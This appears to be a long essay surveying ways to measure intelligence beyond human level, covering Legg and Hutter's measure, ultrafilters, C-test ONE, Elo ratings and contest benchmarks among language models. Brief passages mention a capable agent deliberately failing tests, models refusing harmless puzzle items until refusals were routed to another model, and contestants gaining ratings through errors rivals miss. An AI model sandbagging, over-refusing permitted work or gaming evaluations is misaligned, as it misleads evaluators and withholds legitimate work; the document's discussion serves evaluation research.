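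Suppose two minds earn the same rewards in all environments except those that make up the last millionth of the total weight, where one succeeds at everything and the other at nothing. The abler mind might be able to design wormholes while the other can't, yet their scores differ by less than 0.000001. The equation still ranks them correctly, but a random test would include an environment on which they differ only about once in a million draws. Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples in most of their tests. The scale has no ceiling imposed by human examiners, but minds far above ours might all have nearly the same score, close to the maximum.

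The two agents' scores might be further apart if the more capable agent also learned simple environments faster, because rewards earned during learning count too. Testers can also sample complicated programs more often and correct for this afterwards, as Legg and Veness did to make their estimates more precise. But it would be hard to know which complicated programs to look for when testing minds we don't understand.

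Υ scores are also less informative than they seem. Once we fix the reference machine, a difference in Υ is a difference in weighted expected reward, so in that sense Υ is an interval scale. Its zero is a convention, as on Lem's scale. Legg and Veness give the random agent a score of zero, while Leike and Hutter mention a natural choice of weights that gives it one half. Two agents whose scores differ by 0.01 near the top of the scale may also differ far more in ability than two weak agents whose scores differ by the same amount.

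### Letting the environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents directly instead of giving them numerical scores. To compare two agents, it treats each environment as a voter that chooses whichever agent earns more reward in it, or a tie if they earn the same. The difficulty is turning infinitely many votes into a single result.

Arrow's impossibility theorem is an obstacle when the number of voters is finite. The theorem concerns methods that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If a method always respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two, then one voter must be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. Here the dictator would be a single environment that decides every comparison between agents. Alexander shows that this is inadequate because,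 for any agent and any single environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by repeating the first agent's moves while ignoring everything it observes.

With infinitely many voters, a dictator is no longer necessary. Alexander uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which we can think of as a list of winning blocs of environments. The list must satisfy four rules:

- An empty bloc never wins.
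- If a bloc wins, so does any larger bloc that contains it.
- If two blocs win, the environments they have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any bloc, either it wins or the environments outside it do.

An ultrafilter is free if no single environment is a winning bloc, so no single environment can dictate the ranking. Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning bloc.

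This gives a complete and transitive order. For any two agents A and B, the environments form three blocs: those where A is ahead, those where B is ahead, and those where they tie. The rules ensure that exactly one bloc wins. If A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another, then A beats C wherever the two overlap, and the overlap also wins, so A ranks above C. Adding a new agent never changes the order of the others. A lead of 10,000 in an environment counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that we can multiply all the rewards in an environment by any positive number without changing the task.

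Ignoring margins also makes it possible to prove general facts about agents without understanding how they work. Suppose a "team" of A and B acts like A when its first observation is an even number and like B when it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. This can fail for a measure that counts margins. A's lead over A′ might come from huge wins in environments where the first observation is odd and the team acts like B, while B's lead over B′ might come from huge wins where it is even and the team acts like A.

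But under the same rules, either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning bloc, so the other half has no influence on any comparison. The team therefore always ranks exactly level with one of its members, however badly that member would do in the half where the other takes over.

The choice of ultrafilter raises the same difficulty as the choice of reference machine. If agent A wins in every even-numbered environment and agent B wins in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher. Nobody can use a free ultrafilter in practice, because mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but can't give a concrete example.

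Testing agents is even harder with this comparison than with Legg and Hutter's measure. The four rules imply that, under a free ultrafilter, a finite bloc of environments never decides the ranking. If B beat A in the first billion environments and lost in all the rest, A would still rank higher. Any test we could finish would cover only finitely many environments, so its results could never settle the order. Alexander concedes that chess ratings are far more practical. He values his comparison for what people can prove with it, and considers it better suited to machines that maximise rewards than to humans.

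He also found that rewards alone may not determine which of two agents is more intelligent. For example, a cautious copy of an agent might stop acting once it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments can punish as well as reward, the original may go on to earn much more or lose everything it has gained. Alexander thinks the two agents' relative intelligence ought to depend on how risk-averse we are.

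### Defining an order and finding a mind's place in it

Choosing a reference machine determines how any two minds compare on Υ, even if no human could understand either of them. For people who accept Υ as a definition of intelligence, comparisons above the human level are therefore meaningful, though people may be unable to find out which mind ranks higher.

In the example of P and Q with the original weights, a and b might be only two of infinitely many environments. Together they carry about 0.28 of the weight, so the untested environments may carry up to 0.72. P's lead is only 0.072, a tenth of that, so Q could still score higher overall. If the tests covered 99% of the possible weight, any lead greater than 0.01 would be safe. A finite test could therefore sometimes prove that one mind ranks above another, if they differ enough in fairly simple environments. That seems more likely for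 weak minds than for minds far above ours.

Testers would also need the mind's cooperation. They would have to put it into thousands of artificial environments, reset it so that it couldn't carry over what it had learned, and rely on it to pursue the rewards. A brilliant mind that didn't care about the rewards might score no better than chance. Leike and Hutter note that getting a very low score is as hard as getting a very high one, since an agent that can maximise rewards can also minimise them. A low score could therefore come from a lack of ability, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to fail.

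Legg and Hutter defend the gap between their definition and any practical test by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians check for many and accept that a sequence that passes may still have a hidden pattern, rather than weakening the definition to fit the tests. This is a fair defence of the definition, but statisticians can try out their tests on sequences they have constructed with subtle patterns. Nobody can yet construct two minds above the human level, with a known difference in intelligence, to try out a test of Υ in the same way.

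## Hard tests written by a weaker examiner

Anyone can write a problem whose answer they already know, even though nobody can construct a mind of known intelligence above the human level. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that knowing the answer in advance lets an examiner set and grade problems she could never solve herself. She chooses a solution and derives a question from it, and the examinee has to work back to the solution. If he is right, two of the sceptics' premises fail for such problems, because the examiner can write questions above her own level and mark the answers without having to find them. Legg and Veness had already done both with random programs. Hernández-Orallo also wants to say how difficult each problem is before any human or machine has solved it.

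### Starting from the solution

Suppose the examiner's rule is to square a number and then add the digits of the square. For 4, the square is 16 and its digits add up to 7, which gives 23. For the numbers from 1 to 7, the rule produces

2, 8, 18, 23, 32, 45, 62

A child who knows the rule can work out that 74 comes next, but discovering the rule from the numbers alone is much harder. Discovering the rule is an inverse problem, which means finding what produced a given output. Geologists face one when they infer what lies underground from measurements at the surface.

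The examiner can easily make the problem harder by adding steps to the rule. In one item from Hernández-Orallo's test, each term is a snooker ball and a number. To get the number, the rule multiplies the term's position by the ball's points value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits, and halves the result if it is even. The fourth ball is brown and worth 4 points, so the calculation runs 16, 256, 13, 17, 71, and the term is "brown 71". Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap language model from Google, wrote this rule. It and eleven other models later took the test. Each model saw the first 60 terms and had three attempts at the next five, and all 36 attempts failed.

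So a model can write a problem that neither it nor stronger models can solve, and still have the correct answer to grade against. But this doesn't show how hard the problem is. Building a scale also requires knowing whether the snooker item is harder than another item that every test-taker fails.

### Levin's measure of difficulty

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to solve inverse problems with no insight at all. The searcher runs every possible program side by side, giving each one half as much running time as a program one bit shorter, and checks the output of any program that finishes. A program that is ℓ bits long and needs t steps then finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps of the whole search. The logarithm of this number is Levin's measure, Kt:

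Kt = ℓ + log₂ t

for whichever successful program makes the sum smallest. If that program is 20 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about a billion steps and Kt is about 30. One more bit of length doubles the search, and so does doubling the running time.

Kt is therefore an upper limit on difficulty. Nobody needs to search for longer than this, and a solver with some insight may need far less time. Unlike the complexity K in Legg and Hutter's equation, Kt is computable. But Legg and Hutter note that changing the reference machine changes Kt by at most a constant only if the machines can simulate one another without slowing down too much.

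Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in the original C-test of 1998, the test of letter sequences. They also required every item to have only one reasonable continuation. The letters "a, b, b, c, c" fail this requirement because they fit two rules that are about equally simple. The next letter is "c" if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but "d" if every letter after "a" appears twice. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) describes preliminary experiments in which people's success was related to an item's difficulty and their results correlated with their scores on IQ tests.

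The machine behind that test was a minimal computer with no knowledge of the world. To such a machine, the names of the weekdays are arbitrary strings of letters, so it would rate "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" as much harder than people find it. For the new test, C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo replaces the minimal computer with a language model, which already knows the weekdays, the planets and a great deal else. A rule is then a phrase in English, and its price depends on how surprising the model finds the words:

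price in bits = −Σ log₂ P(token)

where a token is a word or a piece of one, and P is the probability the model gives it after everything before it. A token that the model expects with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits. The difficulty of an item is the price of the cheapest hint that enables the model to continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses in working out the answer.

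### How the test makes an item

Hernández-Orallo illustrates the method with a sequence that begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. We can follow it through the same stages, although it isn't one of the test's items.

A language model, the composer, receives a theme and writes a rule. Its instructions specify how many facts or lists the rule should draw on and how many operations it should apply to them. The two numbers roughly match what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the use of knowledge, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. For example, the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" takes some knowledge of geography and hardly any processing.

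A verifier that hasn't seen the sequence then follows the rule several times. If the runs don't agree, the item is invalid. The Mediterranean rule might fail because one run could include Malta and Cyprus and another could leave them out.

The composer also looks for rivals, which are rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. If the examinee sees only 2, 8, 18 in the number series above, "twice the square" is a rival, because it gives those numbers and then 32. Showing the 23 rules it out. For the countries, "Adriatic countries clockwise from Italy, repeating" is just as short as the intended rule and fits all five names. Both rules continue with Albania, but then the Adriatic rule returns to Italy while the intended rule moves on to Greece. An examiner would have to show at least seven countries to distinguish the two rules.

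In general, the examiner shows more terms until every known rival rule takes clearly longer to describe than the intended rule. The required difference is the length of the shortest "except" clause, so that nobody can defend a wrong answer by adding an exception to the right rule. At this stage, the descriptions are for a reader who hasn't seen the sequence. Otherwise "repeat what you see" would be a nearly complete description of any sequence and would count as a rival to every rule.

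A small language model, the reference machine, must then certify the item. Given the opening terms and a hint, it must produce up to 20 of the terms that follow. The hint "Round the Mediterranean" might be enough, because the visible terms already give the starting point and the direction. If the model needs no hint, the item is rated zero. If it fails even with the full rule, the item doesn't count.

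Finally, the examinees see the opening terms without any hint and have to give the next five. All five must be right.

One of the real items shows how difficulty is calculated. It cycles through the Michelin star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week: 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday, and so on for 13 terms. The reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba. With no hint, or with the hint "basic tastes", it returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste, because the visible terms include only four. With "5 basic tastes", it correctly continued with "umami". That hint counts for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens of working add 10.2, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. The examinees were right in 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common wrong answer was also "sweet".

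### Results

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 71 of the valid items had no serious rival, and the machine certified 51 of those 71.

The twelve examinees ranged from two very small models to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Over the 51 items, the rank correlation between computed difficulty and average success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. The six strongest models succeeded on 98% of their attempts at items below 50 bits. Their success rate fell to 67%, 65% and 37% in the next three bands, and to 19% above 190 bits. This is good evidence that the computed difficulties track how hard the items are in practice, since Hernández-Orallo calculated them without using anybody's success rate.

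He defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Ten of the models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two rankings correlated at +0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ability, about 160 bits.

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve falls below a one-in-three chance of success at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo is most interested in the items between these two points. He calls this region a supra-intelligence window and suggests that it could accommodate models much stronger than the reference machine.

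The reference machine is far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the composer, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is not. It scored 140 bits when it took the test. The experiment shows that a model can set problems for somewhat stronger models when a much weaker model helps decide how much each problem is worth. It doesn't test whether a model can do this for an examinee far stronger than itself.

### Ten items at the top

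The window contains only ten items. If the scale works there, success should keep falling as the difficulty rises.

| Difficulty (bits) | Success of the six strongest models | Success of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0% | 0% |
| 201 | 39% | 19% |
| 202 | 11% | 11% |
| 213 | 0% | 0% |
| 237 | 78% | 39% |
| 242 | 61% | 31% |
| 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 303 | 0% | 0% |
| 303 (the snooker balls) | 0% | 0% |
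| 380 | 6% | 3% |

No such pattern appears. No model solved the easiest of the ten items, at least one solved the hardest, and the two that models solved most often are in the middle. The rank correlation between difficulty and the success of the six strongest models is about −0.2, which means very little with ten items. The ten are clearly harder than the items further down the scale, but there is no evidence that their order is right. The order of the five that no model has solved is a prediction that nobody has yet been able to test.

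According to Hernández-Orallo, the two items at 237 and 242 bits have such high figures because their descriptions spell out lists that Qwen3-14B couldn't recall, such as the colours of the rainbow. An examinee that knows the list doesn't need those bits. He adds that an estimate of Kt can be too high but not too low, since the search may miss the hint with the lowest Kt but can't find one below that minimum. A longer search did lower the figures for both items.

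This is a reasonable explanation, but the models' success revealed that the two items belonged much lower on the scale. There is no such evidence for an item that nobody can solve, so any of the five unsolved items might also belong much lower. In a test for minds far above ours, nearly all the interesting items would have the same problem.

He also acknowledges that ten items is a small sample. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, which is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 56%. He points out that the interval could exclude a rate above one third only if the model had solved none. Twice as many items would probably narrow the interval a lot.

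### Other reference machines

Hernández-Orallo repeated the difficulty estimates with two other small models. With Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's window shrinks to between 178 and 187 bits. With Qwen3-8B it disappears, because the hardest certified item is at 190 bits and Sol's fitted curve doesn't fall to one third until 283 bits. Neither small model certified any of the ten items in the table, so their difficulties come only from Qwen3-14B.

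The difficulty of a single item can also vary a lot between models. One sequence begins "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5", which is the months spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", while Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning needed the whole rule. The item's difficulty is 50 bits on Qwen3-14B, 114 on Qwen3-8B and 128 on Phi-4-reasoning.

In reply, Hernández-Orallo points out that the three machines rank the twelve examinees almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. He also tried giving each item the lowest difficulty rating that any of the machines found. These ratings covered 62 items and predicted success as well as Qwen3-14B's ratings did alone. The results largely answer the worry about reference machines for the models he tested, and they are better evidence than anyone has produced for Legg and Hutter's measure.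 But, as he concedes, they don't help with the hardest items, because taking the minimum changes nothing when only one machine has certified an item. He proposes a series of reference machines, with stronger ones rating harder items.

### Bits as a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo also claims that ability in bits is on a ratio scale, so it would make sense to say one model has twice the ability of another. He reasons that two such scales for the same quantity should differ only in their unit, as metres and feet do. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and a line through zero fitted the comparison almost as well as a line that could cross the axis anywhere. The other pairs of machines gave similar results.

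Two of the twelve models have abilities close to zero on every machine, and they strongly influence where the line falls. Without them, the results are still compatible with a shared zero, but also with a wider range of other values. Individual items don't follow the pattern either. The months item is more than twice as demanding on Qwen3-8B as on Qwen3-14B, not 1.46 times as demanding. Hernández-Orallo describes the comparison as only an empirical check on the possibility of a ratio scale.

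GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is about 160 bits, nearly twice that of Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 87. This means that the items GPT-5.6 Sol solves half the time take nearly twice as many bits to describe as the items Claude Haiku 4.5 solves half the time. Even if the check succeeded completely, it wouldn't follow that GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly twice as intelligent.

Hernández-Orallo justifies the unit on the grounds that each extra bit doubles the effort of Levin's search. But the models can't have been searching that way, because the search could take around 10⁷¹ steps for the 237-bit item, which the six strongest models solved on 78% of their attempts. If they use a much faster method, an extra bit needn't double their effort, and equal differences in bits needn't correspond to equal differences in anything the models do.

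Running time has also contributed little so far. It can add at most about 13.6 bits to an item, and leaving it out changes the correlation with success by only 0.01. Hernández-Orallo keeps it for theoretical reasons and because he expects it to matter more when models reason for billions of tokens.

### When failure isn't a lack of ability

A model may fail an item because the item is ambiguous. Hernández-Orallo checked the battery after the test and found that three of the 51 certified items had a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the sequence "1 Mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb" is supposed to start again with Mary, but the examinees sensibly continued the nursery rhyme. Another uses only the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but the first five numbers all have one digit, so nobody could guess the rule from them. Removing such items strengthens the correlation between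 difficulty and success to −0.84. All three are well below 190 bits, so they don't affect the top region.

The check for rival rules may have missed some, because it depends on how the composer words each rival. The composer words the intended rule in many ways, and the version that takes the fewest bits counts, but each rival is tested only in the wording in which it first appears. The Michelin item passed with 13 bits to spare. Yet inserting "four" before "basic tastes" in its intended rule would produce a rival that fits all 13 visible terms and then returns to "sweet", the examinees' usual mistake. The number 5 added less than one bit to the hint, so "four" would probably add much less than the 20.6 bits needed to disqualify a rival. Hernández-Orallo found that having fewer rivals would have changed hardly any verdicts, but better-worded rivals still might.

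Three of Anthropic's models also often refused to answer, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified the cryptic strings as attempts to trick the models. Refusals were more common on difficult items, and eight of the ten items above 190 bits drew at least one refusal. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions of these models that pass refused requests to another model, and counted any remaining refusals as failures. When the missing answers were excluded instead, the main correlation was −0.79.

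An item can also be easier than its bit count suggests. The 201-bit item keeps two numbers, which start at 1 and 3. At each step it prints the chemical element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, then doubles that number, subtracting 118 if the result exceeds 118. Some models continued the periodic table from the last element shown. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling but missed the second number. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on all three attempts. However, the examinees saw 60 terms, when 27 would probably have been enough to exclude rival rules. By the 60th term, each block of eight elements is appearing twice in a row, so a model could copy the answer without finding the rule.

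### What the sequences leave out

All the items are sequences in English, and the composer drew heavily on Western culture for their themes, most often cuisine, farming and sport. Hernández-Orallo replies that other examiners can change the language and culture by changing the composer and the reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports a more basic criticism of the original C-test, that it is static. The examinee receives a finished sequence and never has to act, explore or deal with the consequences of a mistake. Hernández-Orallo accepts that sequences are only a start and suggests small games as the next step. A game's difficulty would depend on the shortest winning strategy rather than the length of the game's description.

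In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) try to remove culture from the test altogether. Their test for artificial superintelligence is open-ended and doesn't depend on human questions or expected answers. It measures intelligence by how well a system compresses data into a model and uses the model to predict. Leading language models were far from superintelligence, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*.

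Hernández-Orallo, who is a competitor, objects that SuperARC uses a fixed stock of sequences, mostly of zeros and ones, and doesn't rule out alternative continuations. The second objection is important because a short string of zeros and ones usually has several reasonable continuations. SuperARC also treats shared culture as contamination, so it gives people and language models little chance to use most of what they know. C-test ONE instead builds shared culture into the weights it assigns, which would put a mind from a very different culture at a disadvantage.

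It is also unclear what success on the hardest items would show about a superior mind. Those items often have arbitrary rules that leave few traces in the sequence. The snooker rule takes 303 bits to specify without the sequence and 290 bits given 60 terms, so the terms provide almost no information about the rule. Finding it would take a remarkable ability to search for patterns. That ability might not go with better science or planning, and the correlation with Epoch's index settles the question only for models that people can already test in other ways.

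Ciphers are an extreme case. A standard method of scrambling text can be described in one line and run quickly, so it would get a low difficulty score, yet it may be impossible for anyone to work out the method from the output alone. Hernández-Orallo says that no such item gets into the test because the reference machine is a language model without a program interpreter, so it can't do the scrambling. He doesn't want to exclude items simply because nobody has solved them, since planetary motion also looked chaotic until someone found the pattern. But the staircase he proposes needs stronger reference machines, and one that can run a cipher could certify items that are scored as easy but that no examinee can solve.

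## Ranking minds by contests with one another

C-test ONE needs a computed difficulty for every item, and nobody can check the figures for items that no model has solved. Contests don't require these figures. If two minds play the same game a thousand times and one wins nine hundred, we can rank it higher at that game without knowing how hard the game is, how either mind chooses its moves, or how well a person would do. Some researchers think minds above the human level could be ranked entirely by comparing them with one another, without comparing them with people. This works only if someone or something can decide who won.

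### From wins to ratings

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to build a scale from comparisons alone. If people lift two nearly equal weights and say which is heavier, their answers will vary, because the same weight feels slightly different each time. If one weight is much heavier, they will almost always pick it. Thurstone used how often the answers disagreed to calculate how far apart two things are. His method needs no physical measurement, so he could also apply it to the seriousness of crimes.

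Ratings of players usually rely on the same idea with a slightly different formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces this formula to Zermelo in 1928, and recounts that Bradley and Terry discovered it again in 1952. Each player has a strength p, and

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

so a player with ten times another's strength should win ten games for every one it loses. The Elo rating, R, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1:

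expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A leads by 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10, and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

After each game, a player's rating changes by some multiple of the difference between its actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, a player with a 400-point lead gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat. If it wins ten games for every defeat, the gains and losses cancel. A rating is therefore an estimate, and it can start out badly wrong. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, reported that one player had gained 297 points on its September list. Her earlier rating was probably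 too low, since a player is unlikely to improve that much in a month.

A lead of 400 Elo points always means the same odds, which makes Elo look like an interval scale. However, game results don't show that points are the right unit of skill. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that growth in capability could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year on a fixed opponent. Its rating rises linearly, its odds grow exponentially, and its expected score rises more and more slowly as it approaches 1.

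### Odds that multiply

Suppose A beats B at odds of 10 to 1, and B beats C at 10 to 1. Their strengths are then in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, so the model predicts that A will beat C at 100 to 1. We can test this by having A and C play a thousand games, of which C should win about ten. If C won fifty, a single strength for each player couldn't explain the results. The test would work just as well if all three players were far above the human level, as long as we could tell who had won.

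Scales based on human performance lacked a unit that could be reused above the level of the most able person. Odds of 10 to 1 might be such a unit. If we call every 400 points a level, a mind one level above us would beat us at odds of 10 to 1, a mind two levels above us would beat that mind at the same odds, and so on. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these odds multiply, so we would win about one contest in a million against a mind six levels above us.

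That figure depends heavily on the formula. In Thurstone's model, each performance varies along a bell curve. The two models rank the minds in the same order and give nearly the same predictions for closely matched players, but their predictions differ more as the gap grows. From the same two results of 10 to 1, Thurstone's model predicts odds of about 260 to 1 for A over C, instead of 100 to 1. After six steps, it predicts more than a thousand trillion to one, instead of a million to one. A thousand games between A and C might be enough to show which prediction is closer, but checking the longer chain directly would take millions of games.

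A related problem arises when a mind wins every game. The rating that best fits its results is then infinite, because any finite rating implies that its opponents had some chance of winning. Statisticians can avoid this by assuming in advance that enormous gaps are unlikely, but then the estimated gap depends mostly on that assumption. The ceiling argument therefore applies here too, since a mind that beats everybody could be one level above them or six. The remedy is to find opponents in between, which could include weaker versions of the same mind, such as a chess program given less time per move.

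### Chess engines

Chess is the clearest success of this method. CCRL, a group that runs matches between chess programs, rates them without asking grandmasters to judge their moves. In May 2026, its blitz list covered 2,782 programs and nearly two million games (CCRL, 2026). Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, was rated 3792, plus or minus about 10 points.

Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, 910 points lower. Taken literally, the gap means he would score about half a point in a hundred games. But his rating comes from FIDE's list, which is based on games between people, and top players now rarely play serious games against engines. With so few games to connect the two lists, 910 is only a rough guess at the gap.

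Even ratings of engines aren't comparable across lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) links to five lists for different speeds and starting positions. One is for Chess960, which shuffles the back rank much as Good proposed. In February, CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 on that list, from a pool of 562 programs. That rating is 311 points above Stockfish 17.1's on the blitz list, but the newer version isn't necessarily 311 points stronger, because the two lists have different participants and zero points.

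A more serious problem is that strong engines mostly draw. Across the blitz list, 45.9% of games were draws. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports that Stockfish 18 played 27,000 games, winning 8,829, losing 1,398 and drawing 16,773, or 62%. Against its closest rival, a development version of the engine Reckless, it won 579 games, lost 307 and drew 2,114.

The estimated gap between the two depends on how draws are counted. If a draw counts as half a win, Stockfish scored 54.5%, a lead of about 32 points. If draws are ignored, it won 65% of the remaining games, a lead of about 110 points. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) mentions extensions of the formula that include ties. These can describe the draws better, but someone still has to decide what a draw implies about the difference in skill.

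The rating gap also shrinks as play improves. If one engine wins two games in a hundred against another and draws the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of 7 points. Testers therefore often start games from openings that favor one side and let each engine play both sides. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one comes out ahead. This restores some of the differences, but two minds that play chess perfectly would still split every pair of games, however much they differ in other respects.

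### Attacking one another's answers

Most intellectual work, unlike chess, has no rules that determine who won. Marro and colleagues designed a contest for the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer reliably set, answer or mark the tests. Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, counts an answer as correct if no rival can convince the judges of a specific fault in it. This helps because a person who couldn't check a fifty-page proof may still be able to check a counterexample to one of its claims.

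One round of the contest works as follows:

1. A model, the questioner, writes a problem and its own solution.
2. Every other model looks for a mistake in the solution or a defect in the problem. A single objection that the judges uphold removes the problem.
3. Another model, the answerer, tries the problem. If it gives up, the questioner wins.
4. The questioner either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or alleges a specific fault. The fault can be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
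5. The two models can debate the alleged fault for up to five turns each, and models not involved in the dispute then vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides whether that particular fault is real.

If the judges are reliable, a fault they uphold shows that the answer is wrong or impossible to check. But an answer that survives may still contain an error that nobody found. Marro and colleagues accept this, and suggest rerunning the same problems when stronger critics become available.

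They turn the results into ratings with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which each answerer plays against a problem:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − d)))

Here b is the answerer's strength and d is the problem's difficulty. The difficulty comes from the results, so nobody has to label problems as hard or easy in advance. It is the sum of the questioner's general strength and an adjustment for the particular problem.

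The questioner's strength combines skill at writing hard problems with skill at spotting errors, because the results can't separate the two. If an answer survives, either the problem was easy for the answerer or the questioner missed a mistake. Only the first should raise our opinion of the answerer. A model could therefore get a high rating by making errors that its rivals can't spot.

### The eight-model experiment

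Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to four strong models of late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model wrote one problem in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to solve all the other models' problems. GPT-3.5 wrote a valid problem in only eight areas, even with five attempts at each, while the four strong models wrote one in every area. Removing the invalid problems left 1,897 results, of which the answerer won 1,226 and the questioner 671.

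The ratings were consistent with one another. When Marro and colleagues fitted the ratings to four-fifths of the problems, the ratings correctly predicted 92% of the results on the remaining fifth, compared with 65% for a predictor based only on how often answerers win. In a smaller experiment, changing the instructions to the models left the ranking almost unchanged.

Marro and colleagues compared the ratings with results from three mathematics competitions written by people. The rank correlations were 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025. They are high partly because the eight models fall into two groups. On AIME, for example, the four strong models scored between 89% and 96%, and the other four between 6% and 20%. A ranking that put the strong group first and was otherwise random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The comparison is therefore good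 evidence that the contest can separate strong models from weak ones, but very weak evidence that it can order the strong ones.

Those four had also nearly reached the ceiling of the contest. GPT-5.4, a stronger model whose judgments Marro and colleagues used as ground truth, rated between 97% and 99% of their answers correct. Each model faces only its rivals' problems, so the best answerer can run out of hard problems, as it can on a human exam.

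### Weaker judges

To study what happens when judges are much less capable than the contestants, Marro and colleagues had each of the eight models take the place of the human adjudicators, because they couldn't test people against superhuman models. With GPT-3.5 as adjudicator, the ranking of answerers was identical to the one based on human verdicts. No model's verdicts brought the correlation with the human-based results below about 0.98.

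This is less impressive than it seems, because people had little to decide. The questioners disputed about 620 answers, and the judge models settled all but 44 unanimously. People ruled on those 44 and on 17 claims about whether a problem or its solution was sound. The ranking would probably have stayed much the same even if the weak models had judged these cases badly. The cases were not necessarily hard, either. In one that Marro and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3.5 was the only judge shown voting for the answerer, although its explanation described the criticism as valid.

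A second comparison is more informative about the critics. GPT-5.4 judged only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, but agreed with 95% of its critiques. Across all eight models, it agreed with between 88% and 96% of critiques. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. But they also report F1 scores, which combine false alarms with misses, and nearly every model's score is about what it would be with no misses counted. The critiques were therefore probably almost all allegations of error. If so, the 95% shows that the errors GPT-3.5 alleged were usually real, but it doesn't show how many errors GPT-3.5 overlooked.

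When two surviving answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so contradictions reveal some of the mistakes that critics missed. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of strong models. This is encouraging, but two strong models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other. If language models share blind spots, no critic in the contest will find the error, and every model that makes it will get credit.

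The rules also allow trick problems. A questioner could multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask for the factors. No rival could find them or refute the questioner's solution, so the questioner would win every time without being especially intelligent.

### Questions that split the field

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces SepaRank, a contest that gives no credit for such tricks. A model called the proposer writes a question with two possible answers and secretly commits to one of them. Several other models, the solvers, then each report the probability that the proposer chose the first answer. The proposer's score increases with the variance of these probabilities.

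A proposer that asks which of two numbers it has picked earns nothing, because sensible solvers all report 0.5. It also earns nothing by asking for the last digit of a prime factor that nobody can compute. To earn a high reward, it has to find a question that only some of the others can answer, which requires understanding their abilities. If three of five solvers report 0.9 and two report 0.1, the variance of their reports is about 0.15.

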